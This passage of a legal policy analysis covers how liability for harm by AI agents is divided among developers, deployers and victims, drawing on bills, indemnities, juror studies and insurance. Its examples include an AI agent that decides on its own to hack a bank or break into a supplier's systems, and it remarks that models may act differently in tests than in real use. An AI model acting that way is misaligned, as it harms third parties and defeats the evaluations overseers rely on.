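Under joint and several liability, the supplier can demand the full $10 million from either company, and would choose the developer. A company that pays more than its share can recover the excess from the other, which lawyers call contribution. The developer is owed $4 million in contribution but can collect only $1 million, so it ends up paying $9 million.

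An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's liability. If the deployer were solvent and had agreed to indemnify the developer, the deployer would bear the whole $10 million, even though the court found the developer more at fault.

| Arrangement | Supplier receives | Developer bears | Deployer bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several-only, deployer has $1 million | $7 million | $6 million | $1 million |
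| Joint and several, deployer has $1 million | $10 million | $9 million | $1 million |
| Either rule, solvent deployer | $10 million | $6 million | $4 million |
| Either rule, solvent deployer that promised an indemnity | $10 million | $0 | $10 million |

The supplier did nothing wrong and never chose to deal with this developer's model, whereas the developer chose its customer and could have asked for proof of insurance. That is a good reason to make the developer cover the shortfall. The usual objection is that joint and several liability can be very harsh on a company that was barely at fault. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a defendant with 1% of the fault who could have to pay $99,000 of a $100,000 loss.

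Some US states compromise by applying joint and several liability only to a party whose share of the fault reaches a threshold, most commonly 50% or 51%. If the threshold were 51%, a developer with 51% of the fault would bear $9 million of the supplier's loss, and one with 50% would bear $5 million. That $4 million difference is a lot to depend on one percentage point in a jury's estimate.

California courts have used a gentler method, dividing an insolvent party's share among everyone else at fault in proportion to their fault. Suppose the supplier was 10% at fault because it had ignored a known weakness, and the developer was 50% at fault. The developer would cover $2.5 million of the missing $3 million, and the supplier would absorb the other $500,000. The supplier would receive $8.5 million.

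The AI LEAD Act is confusing on this point. The bill before the U.S. Congress says that if a developer and a deployer both contributed to a harm, each may be jointly and severally liable "for the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct". But a company that owes only its own portion is severally liable in the ordinary sense, so a victim in the supplier's position would get $7 million. The Senate Judiciary Committee's summary leaves out the quoted phrase. The sponsors need to settle which rule they mean.

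### Why developers ask for indemnities

A developer may earn a few thousand dollars a year from a customer whose agent could do $10 million of damage. The developer doesn't know what the customer will connect the agent to and can't supervise it. An indemnity from the customer protects the developer from paying for the customer's choices and gives the customer a reason to choose carefully.

Critics think the clauses mostly reflect bargaining power. In *AI Insight Forum* (2023), a statement to the U.S. Senate, Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI argued that a few powerful developers can extract concessions because everyone wants their models. They can then pass liability to smaller companies that have neither the control to prevent harm nor the money to pay for it. The Future of Life Institute says these companies also have limited ability to test the model or add safeguards.

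An indemnity also weakens the developer's reason to take care. In the example, the developer skipped a test. If its customers pay for the consequences, it has little reason to run the test next time, unless they can see that the model is risky and insist on a lower price.

A victim can lose out too. Under several-only liability, the supplier has a $4 million claim against the deployer. If the deployer has also promised to reimburse the developer's $6 million, both claims must be paid from the deployer's $1 million. If the supplier and developer share it in proportion to their claims, as ordinary creditors in a bankruptcy usually do, the supplier gets $400,000 from the deployer instead of $1 million, and its total falls to $6.4 million.

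### Laws that would void the clauses

The Future of Life Institute's product liability bill would make developers, distributors and deployers jointly and severally liable for harm from a defective frontier model, if their conduct was a proximate cause. It would void any clause that makes someone else in the value chain indemnify the developer. The institute's separate model bill on catastrophes, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), has a similar ban but applies joint and several liability only among developers.

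These bans cover only liability under the bills themselves, so an indemnity against an ordinary negligence claim could survive. They also work in only one direction, leaving a developer free to indemnify its customers, which Arnold wanted to allow too. Under the product liability bill, a developer could still claim contribution from a careless deployer, but could not recover more than the deployer's fair share.

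The AI LEAD Act is less clear about indemnities. One section would make a contract term unenforceable if it waives rights, rules out a court or procedure, or "unreasonably limits liability", but the section doesn't mention indemnities. A developer could argue that an indemnity doesn't limit its liability, because the victim can still sue it for the full amount. A court might answer that a clause limits the developer's liability in practice if it reduces the developer's final cost to zero.

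Another section would give some deployers a right to indemnity from the developer, including legal costs. It applies to deployers held liable in place of a developer that is insolvent or can't be reached, which is when they are least likely to recover any money.

Colorado has already enacted a narrower ban, under which neither developers nor deployers can use a contract to escape paying for their own discriminatory acts. The ban applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027 and only to claims under the state's anti-discrimination laws. A developer may still rely on an indemnity if it met its own disclosure duties and the deployer used the system in a way the developer never intended or marketed. The law also requires courts to divide responsibility between developers and deployers according to their relative fault, and it creates no new joint and several liability.

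### The case for letting businesses decide

Colorado's law otherwise leaves contracts between businesses alone. A good argument for this is that companies usually know more about their own costs than a judge does. Suppose a bank has strong safeguards and expects to lose only $50,000 a year from an agent. The developer can't see those safeguards and would charge $200,000 to carry the risk. If the bank takes on the risk in return for a $150,000 discount, it gains $100,000 on average. The developer also gains, because it gives up $150,000 to shed a risk it priced at $200,000. A ban on indemnities would prevent that bargain and might lead the developer to charge careful customers for losses caused by careless ones.

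Nguyen and colleagues take a similar view of the division between developer and deployer. They reason that both are likely to be corporations and can negotiate before the harm or during a settlement afterwards.

That describes the bank better than a small shop, which accepts standard terms without seeing any test results. But size alone is a poor test, because even a large company can't price a fault that the developer hasn't disclosed. A better rule would enforce an indemnity between businesses if the developer had disclosed what it knew about the model's failures and the deployer had enough money or insurance to honor it. The victim should be able to recover from either company, regardless of what the companies' contract says.

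### What mock jurors do with the AI's share

In many American trials, a jury decides percentages like the 60% and 40% in the example. Jurors may think that part of the fault belongs to the AI system itself, which can't pay anything.

Nguyen and colleagues tested how people reassign an AI's share of the fault when the AI is excluded. They recruited 199 Americans online and gave each of them two of four stories about accidental harm: a fake kidnapping, a dangerous weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and a loss of business data. Participants divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the deployer (the company behind the AI system), the person using the system, and the AI. The researchers then told them that an AI system is not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again without it.

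Of the 190 participants who passed the comprehension check on both stories, 69 (36%) assigned some of the fault to the AI at least once, giving 97 usable answers that blamed the AI. In 71 of these answers (73%), when the AI was no longer an option, the victim or the user took on some of its share instead of the deployer taking on all of it.

Three participants who illustrate the range all began by assigning 10% to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI.

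| Participant | Victim | Deployer | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved the AI's share to the deployer | 10% | 55% | 35% |
| Raised everyone's share in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% |
| Raised the victim and user, lowered the deployer | 25% | 30% | 45% |

In a $10 million case where the court deducts the victim's share, the third answer would cut the award from $9 million to $7.5 million. The second answer is harder to criticise, because American law usually divides an insolvent party's share in much the same way. If proportional increases don't count as a problem, the figure falls from 73% to 27% (26 of 95 answers).

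Choosing between those figures means deciding who ought to answer for an AI system's acts, which no experiment can settle. If the law treated the AI like an employee, the company would bear the AI's whole share of the fault. Nguyen and colleagues cite a Pennsylvania case in which a jury assigned 19% of the fault to an employee and 45% to the employer. The court added the two together, which put the employer at 64%, above the state's 60% threshold for joint and several liability.

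In two of the stories, the deployer had not contributed to the harm, so someone who refused to blame the deployer may have been following the facts. But about three quarters of the answers that blamed the AI concerned the other two stories, so this can't explain most of the result.

In the last part of the experiment, participants learned how the law would turn their percentages into money and could revise them with a live calculator. Few did what critics of joint and several liability might expect of jurors, which is to invent a little fault for a rich company so that the victim gets paid. Among participants who learned about a rule with a threshold, 10 of 258 answers (3.9%) moved across it, compared with 3 of 131 (2.3%) in the comparison group. One person raised the deployer's share from 10% to exactly 51% and justified this with an assumption that was not in the story.

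Nguyen and colleagues conclude that joint and several liability for careless deployers and users of generative AI would pose little risk of this kind. They note that Nevada and Oregon generally use several-only liability for negligence but make an exception for hazardous substances. The evidence for the low risk is rather thin. For the 51% rule, the estimated effect was 6.8 percentage points, with a margin of error from slightly below zero to almost 15. The proposed exception also can't help a victim who bears the AI's share alone, as happened in 23 of the 97 answers.

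### How people blame users, developers and AI

A March 2026 study by Carro and Lagnado, *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, included the developer among the parties rated. It consisted of five online experiments with British and American participants. In each, a hacker breaks into bank accounts, and participants rate everyone involved from 0 to 100 on how much they caused the harm and how much blame they deserve.

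The fourth experiment, which had a final sample of 159 participants, is the most useful here. One group read about misuse, in which a malicious user orders an AI to hack the accounts. The developer had released the system despite knowing it could suggest such attacks. The other group read about misalignment, in which the user asks only for money and goes grocery shopping, and the AI decides to hack the bank. This developer had failed to run tests that could have revealed the problem in advance.

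| Party | Misuse: cause | Misuse: blame | Misalignment: cause | Misalignment: blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | 85.7 | 87.5 | 38.1 | 36.4 |
| AI system | 54.3 | 49.2 | 73.3 | 68.5 |
| Developer | 77.9 | 77.8 | 81.8 | 82.2 |

The user's blame more than halved when the AI chose the crime, while the developer's hardly changed. In an earlier experiment with the same misaligned AI but no mention of a developer, the user's blame averaged 49.7. Adding a careless developer lowered it to 36.4, even though the new story also said the user left the AI unsupervised. The AI's blame did not change significantly.

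Describing the AI differently had a similar effect. When the story divided the misaligned AI into a language model that planned and a tool that acted, the user's blame averaged only 28.2, although the user's actions were the same. A defendant's lawyer could use this by emphasizing how many components the system had.

Participants also blamed people more than machines for the same choice. They gave a blame score of 93.9 to a person who decided to hack the bank after a vague instruction to make money, and 73.8 to an AI that did the same.

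These ratings can't supply the percentages a court needs because they don't add up to 100. In the misalignment story, the three blame scores total 187. The developer was also at fault in both stories, so the experiment doesn't show how people would treat a careful developer. The user was a private individual, not a business with staff to supervise the agent. Nguyen and colleagues did not separate developers from deployers either, so neither study shows how jurors would divide fault between the two companies in the $10 million case.

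The studies can still help lawmakers decide what juries should be told. If jurors hear only that an AI can't be at fault, they have to guess where its share of the blame should go, and some will assign it to the victim. If legislators want the company that ran the agent to answer for the agent's conduct, judges should tell jurors so.

Lawmakers can't learn from the studies who ought to pay, because ordinary people's sense of blame may have little to do with who could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. The participants also worked alone from short stories in which the facts were certain, while real jurors argue with one another over disputed evidence.

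### Records needed to divide the fault

Disputed facts are the main difficulty in practice. The court in the example could assign the developer 60% only because it knew which test the developer had skipped. If the records had shown that the developer ran the test and warned the deployer, the court might have assigned the developer 20% and the deployer 80%. Under several-only liability, the supplier would then get $3 million instead of $7 million for the same loss. Under joint and several liability, it would still get $10 million, so long as the developer was liable at all. Bad records therefore harm victims less when their payment depends less on percentages.

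| Question for the court | Useful records | Usual holder |
|---|---|---|
| Should the developer have known about the behaviour? | Test results, incident reports, reasons for release | Developer |
| Did the deployer make it possible? | System prompt, tools, permissions, approvals | Deployer or integrator |
| What did the agent do? | Logs of its actions and of the systems it changed | Deployer and victim |
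| Could someone have stopped it? | Alerts, who received them, who could switch it off | Either company |
| Would the same model do it again? | The exact version of the model and its settings | Developer |

VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, expect AI lawsuits to have "a historic paper trail to tap". That trail should be good evidence of what executives knew, but it may be much less helpful for establishing which permissions a retailer's agent had at a given time.

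Records also have to be kept for as long as victims can sue. The EU requires deployers of high-risk systems to keep logs for at least six months, whereas the AI LEAD Act would give a victim four years to sue after discovering the harm and its cause. A deployer that kept its logs only for the EU minimum could have deleted them long before such a suit began.

The six-year rule in the Future of Life Institute's product liability bill has a similar weakness, because the period can run from the model's release. If an agent caused harm in the sixth year and the victim sued in the seventh, the developer might already have deleted the logs. The period should run from the date of each record. The bill also requires only developers to keep records, although the deployer's 40% depends mostly on the deployer's own records.

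If a company lacks records it should have kept, a court should decide against it on the question those records would have settled. A deployer that can't show what tools it gave the agent, for example, should have to accept that it gave too many, but this shouldn't make it responsible for the developer's missing test. If both companies' records are gone, a court could divide the loss equally between them and let the victim collect the full amount from either.

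This is stricter than current American practice. Federal courts generally presume that lost electronic records would have hurt a party's case only if that party destroyed them to keep them from the other side. That standard makes sense for a company with no duty to keep the records, but it lets a company benefit from never creating any. The stricter rule needs limits, because a small shop can't store everything and customers' conversations contain personal data that privacy law may require it to delete. Legislators should specify a short list of records and let small deployers rely on the integrator to keep them.

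### Insurance that leaves AI out

Much of the dispute over joint and several liability disappears if the deployer has insurance. With $3 million of cover and $1 million of its own, the deployer could pay its full share, and the supplier would receive $10 million under either rule.

Lucas (2026) reports in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* that AI exclusions are spreading through general liability policies, which mainly cover injuries and property damage, and through policies for professional mistakes. Many businesses have lost cover without noticing. Erin Kenneally, whose company DLTASKOP plans to sell evidence about AI risks to insurers, argues that insurers are removing AI cover from policies faster than they are adding it (Hinton, 2026, in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*).

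Other policies don't mention AI at all. According to *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026), this omission could lead to disputes over cyber, professional and third-party claims. The supplier's loss could go uncovered, because a cyber insurer might object that the deployer was the source of the attack, not its victim, and a general liability insurer might object that nobody damaged any physical property.

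Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects disputes over the wording of exclusions. Suppose a policy excludes any injury "arising out of" AI, and the retailer uses an AI agent to plan its deliveries. A driver hurrying to keep to the schedule hits a cyclist. The retailer would call this an ordinary road accident, but the insurer might blame the AI's schedule. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

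In 2025, insurers at Lloyd's of London began backing a policy from the start-up Armilla that pays claims when an AI tool performs worse than expected. This suits a chatbot whose accuracy has dropped, but it may suit misalignment less well, because an agent that breaks into a supplier's systems may show no drop in performance.

Insurance exclusions also undermine indemnities. A small deployer's promise to cover a developer's $6 million liability is worth little if the deployer's insurer won't pay for AI losses. Many liability policies also restrict cover for liability that a business has taken on only by contract.

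### Rewarding precautions without much data

Insurance can make companies more careful if careful companies pay lower premiums. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, point out that insurance gives private companies a reason to measure risk accurately. They warn that it probably won't work without liability, since a company that doesn't have to pay for other people's losses has no need to insure against them.

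To offer the right discount, an insurer must know how well a precaution works. Suppose again that one purchasing agent in 800 causes a $400,000 break-in each year, an average of $500 per agent. A limit on the agent's tools costs $100 a year and halves the risk, saving an average of $250. An insurer that was sure of this could take $250 off the premium, and the retailer would adopt the limit. If the insurer thought there was only a 30% chance that the limit worked, it might offer $75, and the retailer wouldn't adopt the limit because it costs more than the discount.

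The insurer would need a long time to remove the doubt using claims data. With 8,000 agents in each group, it would expect ten break-ins a year without the limit and five with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With 80,000 in each group, it would expect 100 and 50, which would be convincing. But by the time the insurer has that much data, the developer may have replaced the model, and the old model's figures may not apply to the new one.

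Insurers can't simply borrow their methods from cyber insurance either. Kenneally reports that standard cyber controls made no difference in 92% of AI incidents. She has an interest in selling an alternative, but the figure is plausible for misalignment because a strong password doesn't stop an agent that already has permission to use the account.

Testing is a better source of evidence. An insurer could run the agent through 1,000 simulated orders in which breaking in would help, with and without the limit, and repeat the test for each new version. Models can behave differently in tests than in real use, but the results would still justify a larger discount than guesswork would. Insurers could also pool their claims data, and regulators could give them anonymised incident reports, so that each insurer could learn from more than its own losses.

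An insurer can also require a precaution as a condition of cover, without calculating an exact discount. For example, it might insure a retailer's AI purchasing agent only if a person approves every large order. If the retailer ignores the condition, the insurer may refuse to pay and the victim may get nothing. Under compulsory motor insurance in many countries, the insurer must pay the injured person first and then recover the money from the driver who broke the policy's terms. A similar rule for AI would leave the insurer to pursue the careless retailer, since the insurer chose the condition and can check whether the retailer meets it.
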